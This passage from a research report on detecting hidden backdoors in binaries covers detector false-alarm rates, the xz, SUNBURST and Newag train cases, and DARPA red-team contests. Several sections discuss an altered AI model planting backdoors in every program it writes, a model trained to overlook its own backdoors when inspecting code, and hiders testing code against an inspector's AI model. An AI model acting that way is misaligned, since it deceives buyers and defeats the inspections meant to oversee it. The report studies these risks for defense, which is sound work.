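| Project Ire, drivers | 83% | 2% | 83 | about 20,000 | 0.4% |
| Project Ire, hard-target files | 26% | 4% | 26 | about 40,000 | 0.06% |
| Same recall as Gemini, far fewer false alarms | 49% | 0.001% | 49 | about 10 | 83% |

The rows for EMBER2024 and Project Ire are generous, because their recall comes from malware and would probably be lower for hidden backdoors.

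At ten minutes per alarm, one person working full-time would need about 14 years to review the alarms in the first row. Those in the last row would take less than ten hours, although the detector finds the same 49 backdoors. Project Ire's precision on drivers falls from 98 percent to 0.4 percent with no change in its recall or false positive rate.

Running a second detector on the flagged programs would reduce false alarms. If the detectors in the first two rows made their mistakes independently, only about 1,700 clean programs would set off both, along with 46 of the 100 backdoors. But the same odd-looking code may well set off both, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

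If a single model wrote all the programs an inspector receives, backdoors might be far more common than among a million programs from many suppliers. An altered model might put one in every program of a certain kind, while an honest model would add none. If half of the programs were backdoored, the detector in the first row would have a precision of 74 percent. The inspector usually doesn't know how common backdoors are, and so can't tell whether an alarm is strong evidence or almost worthless.

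HumIDIFy's first test, like the one behind GPT-5.2-Codex's clean record on BinaryAudit, was too small to prove much. Thomas ran it on 16 clean builds of two common services, compiled for two types of processor at four optimization levels, and it raised no false alarms. A tool with false-alarm rate f has a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ of raising none on n independent programs. For n = 16, that probability is still 5 percent when f is 17 percent. But the builds came from only two programs, and for n = 2 it is 5 percent even when f is 78 percent.

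HumIDIFy then flagged nine of 392 programs from real firmware. If only the Tenda backdoor counts as a true alarm, the false positive rate was about 2 percent. At that rate, a million programs would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The problem didn't show up in the first test because that test didn't include web servers with unusual logging or remote-login programs with built-in libraries.

### What is normal for a model's machine code?

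All of these detectors learned what is normal from software that people wrote and ordinary compilers translated. None of the tests covered machine code that an AI model wrote directly, so we can only infer how well the methods would work on such code.

HumIDIFy's profiles should transfer best to AI-written code. A web server has no more reason to open outgoing connections when an AI wrote it than when a person did, and the buyer already knows what type of program they ordered. But HumIDIFy recognizes functions by their standard names and by calls made in the usual way, and a model might use neither. A similar problem caused the false alarm on the remote-login program with built-in libraries.

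Stringer depends more heavily on how compilers behave. It has to find separate functions that compare text, but an optimizing compiler may put the comparison directly into the code that needs it. Thomas never encountered this in the firmware and attributes its absence to the very old compilers that manufacturers used. A model might well write comparisons this way throughout a program simply to make the program faster, which would leave Stringer with little to rank.

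Statistical classifiers may have the opposite problem and flag everything. EMBER2024's features include details of the file's header and undocumented metadata that Microsoft's linker adds. A file that no linker has processed might lack this metadata, and a classifier could treat its absence as suspicious in clean and backdoored programs alike. A model that writes the whole file could also fake the metadata, which could lead the classifier to miss a backdoored program.

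Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about the instructions themselves. They suspect that many models for binary analysis have learned the patterns of common compilers, such as how functions begin and end, instead of what the code does. If so, these models would be less reliable on code without those patterns, even if nobody had tried to mislead them.

Zhang and colleagues mention that some security companies also invest in tools that attribute binary code to its source. Such a tool might help an inspector check whether a binary came from the model that supposedly wrote it, but it wouldn't show whether the model had hidden anything in it.

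A classifier trained on many binaries from the same model could learn that the model's unusual optimizations are normal and stop flagging them. But somebody would first have to establish that the training binaries are clean, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve. If the model had put the same backdoor in every binary, the classifier would learn to treat the backdoor as normal.

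## How hidden code in real software came to light

Three of the best-documented cases of hidden code in real software began with a slow login, an unfamiliar phone and trains that would not start. A backdoor detector did not raise the first alarm in any of them. Binary analysis was very important in all three, but mostly afterward, so it helps to separate discovery from confirmation. Discovery is when someone first has a reason to suspect a particular program, and confirmation is when someone has worked out what the hidden code does and what triggers it. Confirmation is roughly what Thomas and Francillon call detection.

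### A slow login

The compression project xz supplies a library, liblzma, that many Linux programs load. SSH is the standard way to log in to a machine remotely, and on Debian and several other distributions, its server loads liblzma indirectly. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) recounts that a contributor known as "Jia Tan" spent two years earning trust within the project before adding a backdoor.

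Most of the malicious code was in compressed files that looked like test data. The step that built it into the library was only in the release packages, so a reviewer who read the public repository would not have seen that step. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two infected releases to late February and March 9, 2024. The backdoor became public on March 29, about a month after the first infected release.

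Andres Freund, who found the xz backdoor, wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. Over several weeks, he had noticed that SSH logins on a Debian test system used a lot of processor time. A rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Valgrind, a tool that checks a running binary for memory errors, also reported problems.

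Freund recorded which instructions ran with the backdoor active and inactive, found where the recordings diverged, and examined that point in a debugger. The hidden code had redirected a function that checks signatures during login. It also checked for signs of debugging, and when he first started the server by hand, the slowdown disappeared. When he published his findings, he did not yet know what would trigger the code.

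Reverse engineers had a preliminary answer within about a day. *Re* (Patrakov, 2024), a reply on the same mailing list, relayed a summary by cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. The attacker sends a command inside the cryptographic key that a client presents at login. The backdoor decrypts the command and checks that it was signed with the attacker's private key. If either step fails, the login continues as usual.

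This is why a tester without the private key could not trigger the backdoor. The server would answer every login attempt normally, however many the tester sent. The signature also covers the server's key, so a command recorded on one server would not work on another. For the same reason, Valsorda thought nobody could write a reliable scanner that tested servers over the network.

However, the signature check protected only the payload. The code that prepared the redirection ran whether or not anyone sent a command, and Freund had noticed the delay caused by its slow search through tables of function names. Even asking the server for its help text took half a second instead of a hundredth of a second. Valsorda commented that the backdoor "got caught by chance". A model with time to test its own work might well remove such a delay. Freund also recognized the delay because he knew how long a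 login normally took. In a program that nobody had used before, it might go unnoticed.

In the first day's analysis, Valsorda described the backdoor as a way to run commands, not a way around the login. The security company Kaspersky later reported on its research site, Securelist, that the backdoor also let the attacker log in with any username and password, and that it suppressed the log entries for those logins.

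### Scanning for xz afterward

Freund's announcement of the xz backdoor included a script by Vegard Nossum that estimated whether a system's SSH server was vulnerable. According to Binarly's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Puzzle* (2024), most early detection tools checked version numbers, file hashes or characteristic text. Many of the virus scanners on VirusTotal recognized the original malicious component, but almost none recognized the library after one Linux distribution had recompiled it with the backdoor inside.

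Binarly, a company that sells binary analysis, has a scanner that looks for the technique the xz backdoor used. When a program starts, a library can choose the version of a function that best suits the processor. The backdoor took control during that choice, and the scanner checks the code that makes the choice for signs of tampering, without running it. Binarly says the false positive rate is close to zero but gives no test results to support that.

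In 2025 Binarly ran this and similar checks on nearly 15 terabytes of Docker images, or ready-made packages of software. Twelve Debian images still contained the backdoor. Binarly then searched for images built on top of those, which brought the total to more than 35, although it had scanned only a small part of the public collection. Static analysis therefore found infected files that nobody had reported, but only because people had already worked out the technique from a known example.

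### An unfamiliar phone

SolarWinds sells Orion, a platform that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the system that builds Orion and added a backdoor, later named SUNBURST, to its official updates. US officials considered Russia's foreign intelligence service the likely culprit.

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* reports that the attackers tested whether they could insert code in October 2019, began adding the backdoor to releases on February 20, 2020, and removed it from the company's systems in June. SolarWinds learned of it on December 12, almost ten months after the first infected release.

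Before then, SolarWinds had investigated suspicious activity at one customer, together with that customer and two outside security companies, but nobody found the cause. A second incident, in November, also went unexplained. In hindsight, the company believes both may have been related to SUNBURST.

FireEye, a security company that the attackers had also broken into, made the discovery. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) that an alert in late November showed a second phone being registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. This is common when popular new phones come out, but staff checked and found that the employee had not registered one.

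More than 100 people then worked on the investigation. FireEye announced the break-in on December 8 without yet knowing how the attackers had got in. The earliest trace led to a server running SolarWinds software. In GBH's *How a cybersecurity firm uncovered the massive computer hack* (2020), Mandia recalled the team's reaction: "We can't find anything bad on it right now".

FireEye decompiled the whole platform. The update contained 14 gigabytes of data in more than 18,000 files, over 4,000 of them executable. Decompiling them produced millions of lines of code, in which the analysts found the backdoor, SUNBURST. Further analysis revealed a feature that made SUNBURST stop operating, and FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy used it to disable many copies. Disabling the backdoor did not remove attackers who had already moved deeper into a network.

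This case is the best evidence of the three for what binary analysis can find. The analysts didn't know which file to look at or what the code would look like. But thousands of hours of other work had given them strong grounds to believe something was there. Mandia said there's "no magical wand" for finding backdoors in trusted software, according to The Record.

Such a search would take much less work now. At the $13.50 per binary that GPT-6 Astra averaged on ReverseEngBench, one pass over 4,000 executables would cost about $54,000, and a customer could afford to run it before any break-in. But even a false positive rate of 1 percent would produce about 40 false alarms per update, and an ordinary customer wouldn't have the reason to keep looking that FireEye's analysts had after their break-in.

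### Trains that would not start

In early 2022 an independent Polish workshop, SPS, finished overhauling an Impuls train for the regional operator Lower Silesian Railways. The train's computer showed that the train was ready, but the motors got no power. A second train failed in the same way after its overhaul, and so did one at a workshop in another city.

According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), the manufacturer, Newag, said a "safety system" had blocked the trains. The roughly 20,000 pages of maintenance instructions did not mention such a system. SPS searched the web for "Polish hackers" and hired members of Dragon Sector, a group known for winning hacking competitions.

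The team found a debugging connection on the train's computer and copied its memory out byte by byte. Few tools could disassemble code for that processor, so they extended Ghidra. They then compared the memory of trains that ran with that of trains that didn't. This was difficult because almost every train had a different software version. Still, they found some values that were set in one train and zero in another. After the team changed those values on a spare computer, a locked train started.

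Redford, Q3K and MrTick, in *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, their conference talk, date the first unlocking to August 2022. At that point they could start a train but could not explain why it had stopped. The explanation took months more and came from reading the code. One of the conditions looked like this, with variable names that the researchers supplied:

```
53.13845 < lat && lat < 53.13882 && 17.99011 < long && long < 17.99837
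```

These map coordinates enclose a strip about 40 meters by 550 meters at the site of a competing manufacturer and repair company in Bydgoszcz. Other conditions covered other workshops, and a train that spent at least ten days in one of them would no longer run. Some trains also locked after someone replaced a certain component, and one had code to make it fail after a million kilometers.

Another train reported a broken compressor on November 21, 2022, although mechanics found nothing wrong with it. Its software was written to report the fault when the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. That condition is true only in the last ten days of November and the last eleven of December, though the programmer presumably meant "any time after November 21, 2021". The train had been out of service on those days in 2021, so the fault appeared a year late.

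Dragon Sector analyzed the software of 29 trains and found undocumented behavior in 24. It isn't clear how long the code had gone unnoticed. The operator bought its trains in 2016, but an update could have added the locks at any time before they took effect.

Newag disputes the researchers' account and is suing SPS and the Dragon Sector members for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking about €1.37 million, according to Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. Newag had said publicly that someone had interfered with the trains' security system, but Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company now accepts that Dragon Sector did not modify the software. Coordinates of rival workshops are much harder to explain as a programming mistake than a missing equals sign.

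In this case the payload was easy to notice because the train wouldn't move. The workshop had neither the source code nor help from the manufacturer, so only the binary could show whether the cause was a fault or a lock. The locks were expensive for operators, who told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, according to Calendify's *We've not been trained for this*, the abstract of a follow-up talk.

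### Explaining a suspect or finding one

These cases mostly support the claim that binary analysis is better for explaining what a suspicious program does than for finding one that nobody suspects. The exception is Valgrind, whose error reports contributed to Freund's suspicion. But Valgrind detects memory errors, so it reported a flaw in how the backdoor worked, not the hidden access.

Routers and other devices provide counterexamples. Thomas's Stringer found the backdoor in Q-See video recorders although no particular device had shown signs of trouble. TLDR's *Daemon Tools Backdoored, Robot Mower Hijacked, 38 OpenEMR CVEs Found* (2026) reports that a researcher at Tanto Security more recently reverse engineered a PUSR industrial router and found undocumented administrator access (user ID 0).

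A third example looks a lot like the backdoored `sudo`. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11405* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a device whose web server first checks a password normally. If that check fails, the server compares what the user typed with a second password stored in the device's settings. A match gives administrator access. The entry gives the function's exact address, so somebody had evidently disassembled the program, but they could have done so before or after anyone suspected a backdoor.

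In August 2026, researchers at the security company VulnCheck reported hidden remote access in 20 router models from the Chinese manufacturer Zbtlink. In Paganini's account, *Researchers Discover Hidden Backdoor in 20 Router Models Allowing Remote Root Access* (2026), the discovery began with a router on a researcher's desk that kept trying to contact an outside server, so the first clue was network traffic. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) adds that there is no public evidence of anyone using the access against customers.

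So the claim generally holds, but it has exceptions. Firmware analysts do find backdoors that nobody suspected, particularly fixed passwords or extra accounts in small devices. The xz backdoor and SUNBURST were much better hidden, in far larger systems where nobody had a particular reason to start reading the code.

People wrote the hidden code in all these cases, and the first clue usually came when someone noticed a mismatch with what they already knew. Freund remembered faster logins, the FireEye employee knew which phones were theirs, and the workshop had seen the trains arrive under their own power. A buyer who receives a new program from a model has no such history to compare it with. But network traffic to an unexpected server would be just as visible, whoever wrote the code.

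### Only the failures are on record

These cases include only backdoors that someone noticed, so they can't show what share of all backdoors people find.

Suppose the public record contains 14 backdoors. Ten were discovered through their symptoms, and analysts found the other four by inspecting code that showed no symptoms. The record would look the same whether inspection had caught four of five symptom-free backdoors (80 percent) or four of 80 (5 percent).

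The same selection affects the comparison between finding backdoors through symptoms and finding them through inspection. People can notice a backdoor that causes symptoms without searching for it, but someone has to look for the others. Kokkonis and colleagues note that people often don't audit code for backdoors because it takes so long. A lack of discoveries may therefore reflect a lack of searching as much as any weakness in the tools.

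Publicity distorts the picture in the other direction, because stuck trains and a break-in at federal agencies become famous, while a password in a router may get only a short advisory. Binary analysis may well have made more first discoveries than the well-known cases suggest. The known figures for how long backdoors stayed hidden are also biased, because they leave out any backdoor that is still hidden, even one that has been there for 15 years.

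### Has an AI tool found one?

As of early December 2026, no public account seems to credit an AI tool with first finding deliberately hidden code in a shipped commercial binary. The published successes are of other kinds, since the BinaryAudit benchmark covers only planted backdoors and Project Ire's results concern malware. Michał Kowalczyk, who helped unlock the Polish trains, worked on BinaryAudit with Grabowski and colleagues.

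The nearest case is a login flaw in Ghidra Server, which lets teams share their reverse engineering work. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude found the flaw. In one mode, the server sends the user 64 random bytes and checks that the user has signed them with the right private key, but the flaw let someone bypass this check. Calif says the flaw resembles a backdoor in its effect, but "there's no evidence it was intentional". Ghidra's source code is also public, so the find doesn't show that an AI tool can do the same with only a binary.

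The lack of a public case is weak evidence that AI tools can't find hidden code in real software. The agents that did best on ReverseEngBench had been available for only a few months, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused many of its tasks. Advisories such as the Spanish one don't always describe how the flaw was found, so an AI tool may already have found hidden code without public credit.

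## Tests against a red team that could study the detectors

Real cases rarely show how much the attackers knew about the tools that might expose them, but the organizers of a staged contest can decide this in advance. Between 2012 and 2019, the US military research agency DARPA funded three series of such contests. In each, red teams, groups hired to play the adversary, planted malicious behavior or security flaws for other teams to find. In the first series, APAC, the red teams received copies of the detectors while still writing their apps.

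### How the APAC contests worked

DARPA set up APAC (Automated Program Analysis for Cybersecurity) to help analysts keep malicious Android apps out of a Defense Department app store. Five Directions' *Automated Program Analysis for Cybersecurity (APAC)* (2016), the final report from the company that ran the experiments, describes six rounds, called engagements. Each went roughly like this:

1. Research teams, mostly from universities, sent Five Directions the current versions of their detection tools.
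2. Five Directions passed the tools to the red teams, who could test their apps against each one.
3. The red teams delivered finished apps. Five Directions spread these across the experiments by size, type of attack and which tool, if any, they attacked.
4. The research teams searched the apps and reported where the malicious code was, what triggered it and what it did.

From the second engagement on, the research teams also demonstrated their tools by analyzing sample apps with the red teams. But the red teams' copies could go out of date, because the research teams kept working on the tools after handing them over.

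From February 2013 until late 2014, a control team analyzed the same apps with existing tools. Its results were supposed to show how much the new tools added.

### Results by engagement

The first two experiments, with 26 and 16 apps, mostly taught Five Directions how to run a contest. In the first, many teams didn't say clearly whether their tool had found the malicious code or a person had found it by reading. These are the later results:

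| Experiment | Setting | Apps | Research teams | Control team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1C, February 2013 | On site | 10 | Four of seven scored below the control team | 60% |
| 2A, June–July 2013 | Take-home | 16 | All scored above the control team | 5 of 16 |
| 2B, July 2013 | On site | 8 | The best team tied with the control team | Tied for first |
| 3A, March 2014 | Take-home | 10 | Two at 90%, three at 60–70%, one at 30% | 10% |
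| 3B, April 2014 | On site | 4 | One got 3 right, one got 2, four got 1 | 1 of 4 |
| 4A, September–October 2014 | Take-home | 14 | Two found everything, two missed one app | 1 of 14 |
| 5A, March–April 2015 | Take-home | 12 | Three found everything, the others 75% and 67% | None |
| 5B, April 2015 | On site | 3 | Four found everything, one found 2 | None |
| 6A, September–October 2015 | Take-home | 8 | Three found everything, one 75%, one found 1 | None |
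| 6B, October 2015 | On site | 4 | Two found everything, the others 3, 2 and 1 | None |

The take-home experiments in the table lasted one or two weeks, and the on-site ones between five and ten hours.

In 3B, the teams were even worse at detecting malicious code than their poor scores suggest, because one of the four apps was harmless and six of the seven teams classified it correctly. On the three malicious apps, the teams made only four correct detections out of a possible 21. Four research teams found no malicious code, while the control team found some in one app.

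The result of 90 percent against 10 percent in 3A is also weaker evidence for the new tools than it seems. The control team were students, only two of whom had taken part before, and the experiment took place at the end of their academic quarter. The team never used the question service that told other teams whether they had found the right thing. On the easier apps of 2013, the control team had twice kept up with the researchers.

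By 2015 the best research teams were very good at this task. Fraser, who managed the program for DARPA, said of its first three years that analysts with APAC tools could vet about one app a day with at least 80 percent accuracy. Two of the five teams fell short of 80 percent in the take-home experiment that spring, so his summary describes the leading teams better than the whole group.

The "one app a day" figure is also uncertain, because teams reported their own hours for take-home work. When Five Directions timed the teams in February 2013, they spent roughly 1.5 to 4 times as many hours in the room as they reported, though some of that time went into writing up results.

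Results also depended heavily on the analyst. In the 2015 experiments, nearly every team spent most of its time on human analysis and little on running the tools. Fraser noted that experienced analysts at the University of Utah were much faster than their colleagues using the same tool. APAC therefore measured tools and skilled people together, and its results are weak evidence of what the tools would have found by themselves.

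### Noiz2 and ConferenceMaster

The teams did worst in experiment 5A on two apps whose payloads closely resembled the apps' intended behavior. One was Noiz2, the game that searched the local network for eight hours instead of 30 seconds. According to Fraser, the red team had broken the malicious behavior into 30 to 40 pieces and spread them throughout the program, so no single piece would have looked like a network scanner.

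The other, ConferenceMaster, stored the numbers and passcodes of conference calls and dialed them automatically. Under certain conditions it showed the correct number on the screen but dialed the attacker's number first, so the attacker could intercept the call and listen.

On average, teams took longer to analyze ConferenceMaster than any other app in that experiment, although some finished quickly. To spot the problem in the code, an analyst had to understand a subtle detail of how Android apps pass requests to one another. But the effect was fairly easy to reproduce by running the app under the right conditions, and Five Directions thinks this may have helped some teams.

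The app had more than 15,000 lines, but only about a tenth were its own. The rest came from libraries, which a searcher can often recognize and set aside. A program that a model writes from scratch in machine code may have no recognizable library code to set aside.

### The Oracle

In experiment 2A, many teams stopped as soon as they found something suspicious. Often it was an ordinary bug, and the planted code was elsewhere. Five Directions then introduced the "Oracle", an email service that told a team whether it had found the planted behavior.

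At first, the Oracle also told a team to keep looking if it was on the right track but gave too little detail, which could have led the team to drop a good lead. From the fourth engagement, the Oracle could also ask for more detail. It did so whether or not the team was right, so that the request would not reveal the answer.

Teams sent more than a hundred queries in 3A and almost two hundred in 4A, and most spent far longer on each app than they had in 2A.

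An inspector outside the laboratory has no Oracle, so after finding one bug they can't know whether something worse remains. APAC's detection rates therefore probably overstate how much real inspections would catch. But the inspector, unlike the contestants, can reject the program for the bug alone.

Harmless apps caused a different problem because teams couldn't tell when to stop analyzing them. In 3A, Meetloaf, then classed as harmless, took the second-longest time to analyze. Five Directions concluded that analysis would take much longer in a real app store, where most apps are harmless. DARPA later decided that a weakness in Meetloaf was serious enough to count as a correct find, so teams that had called the app harmless were marked wrong.

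Every app from experiment 4A onward was malicious, so these experiments provide no false positive rate. In 4A the teams also knew that every app was malicious, and Utah spent 152 hours on a single app because it was sure there was something to find. Few inspectors would spend that long on a program that might well be clean.

The rules also made the search easier than it would be with machine code. The apps were in Java, the research teams had the source code, and the red teams were not allowed to obfuscate it. One red team renamed functions and variables so that people couldn't easily compare its apps with the open-source projects they were based on. The research teams objected that this was too close to obfuscation, and Five Directions had clean versions sent out. According to Fraser, four of the seven research tools didn't need source code, but compiled Android apps normally keep more names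 and structure than machine code does.

### VET and STAC

The second program, VET, covered the software inside phones, routers, printers and other devices that organizations buy. DARPA's *Vetting Commodity IT Software and Firmware* describes a common view in government and industry that checking every device in a large organization is "so difficult that it is unapproachable". Fraser lists Firmalice, the tool that finds ways past a login, among the program's results.

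VET also had red teams. *HAVoC* describes five challenges that the Information Sciences Institute in California built for the kind of configurable chips found in routers. The smallest used 300 lookup tables, the basic building blocks of such a chip, and the largest used 140,000. Searchers received a user guide and the finished circuit with its signal names scrambled, but no source code.

That is very close to what a buyer would get from a model that writes machine code, although a circuit is not a program. Some of the challenges tested for false alarms as well as detection. ISI published the design of the challenges but no detection results.

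Much more is public about STAC, the third program. DARPA's *STAC* explains that once defenders make one class of flaw hard to exploit, attackers move to another. The program therefore looked at flaws in the algorithms themselves. Some let a small input use up a program's time, memory or disk space. Others reveal a secret through the time a program takes or the size of its messages.

CyberPoint International's *Complexity and Side-Channel Adversarial Integrated Defects (CASCAID)* (2019) is the final report of one of the two red teams. The company wrote 16 Java programs with more than 50 distinct flaws. The searchers got only bytecode, which is compiled Java. They had to answer specific questions, such as whether an attacker could fill the disk by sending less than a certain amount of data, and the right answer was sometimes no.

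These were vulnerabilities and not backdoors with a secret password. But CyberPoint planted them on purpose and made them look like ordinary design mistakes, so STAC is probably the best public evidence on how well people and tools find something like a bugdoor. The results were mixed:

- CyberPoint put an encryption weakness into two programs in the last engagement, and no team found it in either one. The teams had concentrated on code that handled the secret directly.
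- A flaw in a widely used file-upload package made CyberPoint's programs vulnerable in the third through seventh engagements. No team ever reported it.
- All teams missed a disk-space flaw in the third and fourth engagements. CyberPoint rebuilt it for the seventh, and all seven teams found a problem in that code, though they exploited it by a simpler route than the one CyberPoint had in mind.

The searchers also kept finding flaws that CyberPoint had not intended. The company called these accidental flaws its "greatest enemy". A team needed only one flaw per question, so a team that found an accidental one often did not have to look for the planted one. CyberPoint ran simple fuzzers every night to find accidental flaws first, but the fuzzers missed many.

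STAC had a stronger control team than APAC did. Two Six Labs' *Baselining Algorithmic and Side-Channel Issues with Challenges Exploitation (BASIC)* (2019) describes how the company refined six ways of working with existing tools, from decompiling a program to measuring its resource use, and built a small tool itself. CyberPoint thought the control team and the research teams ended up more closely matched than the final scores suggested.

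In the last engagement, the researchers did better than the control team on one of CyberPoint's questions and worse on two, not counting two that the control team had misread. The researchers outperformed the control team on the questions from the other red team, Raytheon BBN.

### What the hider gains from seeing the detectors

Fraser's argument for inspecting software before use depends on the hider facing "an unknown set of analyses". APAC reduced that uncertainty by giving the red teams the detection tools, but the best research teams still found everything in three consecutive take-home experiments.

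This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that disclosing the tools is harmless. Every APAC experiment gave the red teams the tools, so there is no baseline for comparison. The red teams also couldn't study the analysts, who did most of the work in what Fraser called "a contest between humans".

STAC gives a small example of what a hider can do with such knowledge. After the fourth engagement, CyberPoint learned that the research teams' tools relied more on static than on dynamic analysis. It then designed part of its next program so that an analyst would have to run the code to see what it did. No team found the flaw in that part. CyberPoint thinks the design may have been the reason, but a single flaw is too little evidence to confirm it.

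CyberPoint tried to check its own programs with some of the better research tools but got no usable results. A code model that can already operate Ghidra and read a tool's source code might have less trouble with them.

Knowing how a detector works helps a red team most when the detector classifies code without human review. The AI agents that altered malicious Android apps needed only three queries on average to get past such detectors. When a skilled analyst interprets the results, the red team can test its code against the tool but not against the analyst's judgment.

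Most of the tools an inspector would use are public, including Ghidra, angr, AFL++ and ROSA. The inspector can still keep private which tools they use, with what settings, and what they look for. For example, a hider who knows how Firmalice works may not know which operations the inspector has listed for protection. Nobody appears to have measured how much this secrecy helps the inspector.

### What each side pays

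An inspector pays for every program, whether or not it hides anything. Suppose a share π of the programs is malicious, an analyst needs a hours to find the malicious code when there is some, and gives up after T hours when there seems to be none. If the analyst always succeeds on malicious programs, the average cost per program is:

- πa + (1 − π)T

With a = 5 and T = 20, inspection takes an average of 5 hours per program if every program is malicious, as in APAC's last experiments. If only one in a thousand is malicious, the average is almost exactly 20 hours, and it depends almost entirely on how long an inspector is willing to spend on a clean program. If a hider makes malicious code harder to find, the inspector must raise T for all programs or miss more malicious ones.

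The hider does most of the work once, at the start. CyberPoint mentions five developers, and its contract ran for four years. If all five worked full-time throughout, they spent at most about 800 hours on each flaw, including the time to write the programs and tests. At Fraser's rate of one app a day, an inspector could check 100 apps in 800 hours. By this very rough comparison, which combines figures from two programs, an inspector would spend far less time than the hider if there were only a few suspect apps, but far more if there were thousands.

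Reuse also helps the side hiding the flaws. CyberPoint built a system that automatically combined its programs and flaws and varied the code so that searchers couldn't find a flaw by comparing two versions. Once the system existed, making another variant took comparatively little effort.

AI makes it less expensive both to inspect programs and to hide behavior in them. Spending a person-day on each of 100,000 programs would take about 400 years of work. At $13.50 per binary, GPT-6 Astra could make one pass over all of them for $1.35 million, not including the cost of checking the alarms. But Mada altered five models for only about $30 in computing costs. The cost of inspection still grows with the number of programs, but the cost of hiding behavior hardly does, because one altered model can serve any number of customers.

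### Many chances to catch one author

Scale has one serious drawback for the hider, because every backdoored program is another opportunity to get caught. Let p be the chance that an inspector catches any one backdoor. If the catches are independent, the chance of at least one catch among n backdoors is:

- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

BinaryAudit's best agent at launch caught 49 percent of backdoors. If detections are independent, a detector with that recall has a 96.5 percent chance of catching at least one of five backdoors. Even a detector with a 5 percent chance of catching each backdoor would catch at least one of 50 about 92 percent of the time. After one catch, the inspector has good reason to distrust everything else from the same author.

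The formula also applies to repeated inspections of one program, but each extra inspection raises the chance of a false alarm. If five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on BinaryAudit were independent, they would raise its recall from 49 to 96.5 percent and its false positive rate from 17 to 61 percent.

The runs would not be independent, though. A detector often misses a backdoor for a reason that is still there the next time, such as a function it never examines or a call it takes for a normal feature. The results of Claude Opus 4.6 on three backdoored copies of the login program Dropbear show how much difference this makes. It passed two tasks in 67 percent of runs and failed the third every time, for an average of 44 percent:

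| Five runs on one of these backdoors, chosen at random | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|
| Formula, with p = 0.44 for every backdoor | 95% |
| Using the separate rate for each backdoor | 66% |

If the model can't find the third backdoor, more runs wouldn't raise the second figure above 67 percent. Each rate comes from only a few runs, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between them. Similarly, if a model hides 50 backdoors in the same way across different programs, a detector that can't find that kind will miss all 50.

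Different detectors can also share a weakness. In APAC's experiment 3A, none of the seven teams solved the app Entomologist. If the teams' misses had been independent, their success rates imply a chance of at most about 1 in 2,500 that all seven would miss a given app, and roughly 1 in 250 that they would all miss at least one of the ten apps. Something about Entomologist evidently made it hard for every team, despite their different tools.

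Recurring misses also make a copy of the detector more useful to the hider. If runs were independent, getting past the hider's own test would not change a backdoor's chance of being caught by the inspector. In the Dropbear example, a single miss makes it more likely that the backdoor is the one the model never finds, so the chance that the next run catches it drops from 44 to 27 percent.

### When AI both hides and searches

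In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), teams built AI systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws, or 37 percent, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Axios reported that in the final in August 2025, the systems together found 77 percent of 70 planted flaws and another 18 that the organizers hadn't planted. The planted flaws were spread across 54 million lines of code, according to DARPA.

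No team of human analysts working at one app a day could read that much code. But the systems had source code, and a find counted only if it came with an input that crashed the program, so a backdoor like the one in `sudo`, which never causes a crash, would not have counted. The flaws also came from organizers testing the systems, not from an AI trying to beat them.

In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, autonomous systems attacked one another's software and submitted new binaries as they went, for prizes of up to $6.75 million. Thompson and Vidas (2018) describe an analysis system that vetted those binaries for attempts to interfere with the competition's infrastructure, so the organizers treated machine-submitted code as untrusted by default. Their task was much narrower than looking for any hidden behavior, because they were looking for one kind of rule-breaking on a platform they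 controlled.

The biggest change from APAC is that the hider can use a copy of the analyst. APAC's red teams could run the tools, but they couldn't test their programs against a human analyst, such as an expert from Utah. If the inspector relies on a commercial AI model, a hider with access to that model can ask it to examine a backdoored program as often as they like. The inspector can still keep the instructions and supporting tools secret, but the model may well have the same weaknesses when given different instructions.

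The most worrying arrangement is to have the same model write and inspect a program. The model would probably apply the same standard of normal code in both roles. Someone who deliberately altered the model could also have trained it to ignore its own backdoors. No published test has measured either effect on machine code, so it isn't known how much recall an inspector would lose.

The results on BinaryAudit's dnsmasq tasks and ReverseEngBench's protected binaries do suggest that models from different companies have somewhat different weaknesses.

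Combining different kinds of tools may help more than combining different models. A February 2026 analysis of AIxCC drew on the finalists' source code, records of their systems' runs and discussions with every team. According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, traditional tools remained effective at finding common bugs, while AI was better at reasoning through complicated ones. A tool that only compares system calls could still flag a backdoor that a model classifies as an ordinary feature.

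Inspectors also have to combine the results sensibly. In STAC's later engagements, the research teams discussed their answers and tried to agree. CyberPoint saw the most confident person take the lead even when their answer was clearly incomplete, and a team with a better answer could take a long time to speak up. AI agents might well have the same trouble, since their reports can sound equally confident whether or not they did the work. A safer rule is to investigate any specific finding that a single detector supports with a working trigger, even if all the others find nothing.

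## Checking machine code against a reference or a proof

A buyer who commissions a program can require the author to deliver something to check the binary against, such as source code or a mathematical proof, and reject the binary if the check fails. The buyer then doesn't have to find hidden code or decide whether a failure was deliberate.

### Comparing machine code with its source

If a model delivers both readable source code and fast machine code for a program, translation validation can check whether that machine code behaves as the source specifies, no matter who or what wrote it. The check covers every input, unlike the tests that SuperCoder's assembly had to pass.

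As a small example, the source multiplies a 32-bit number x by 8, and the machine code instead shifts the bits of x three places to the left, written x ≪ 3. The validator asks a solver:

- is there a 32-bit x for which (8 · x) mod 2³² ≠ x ≪ 3?

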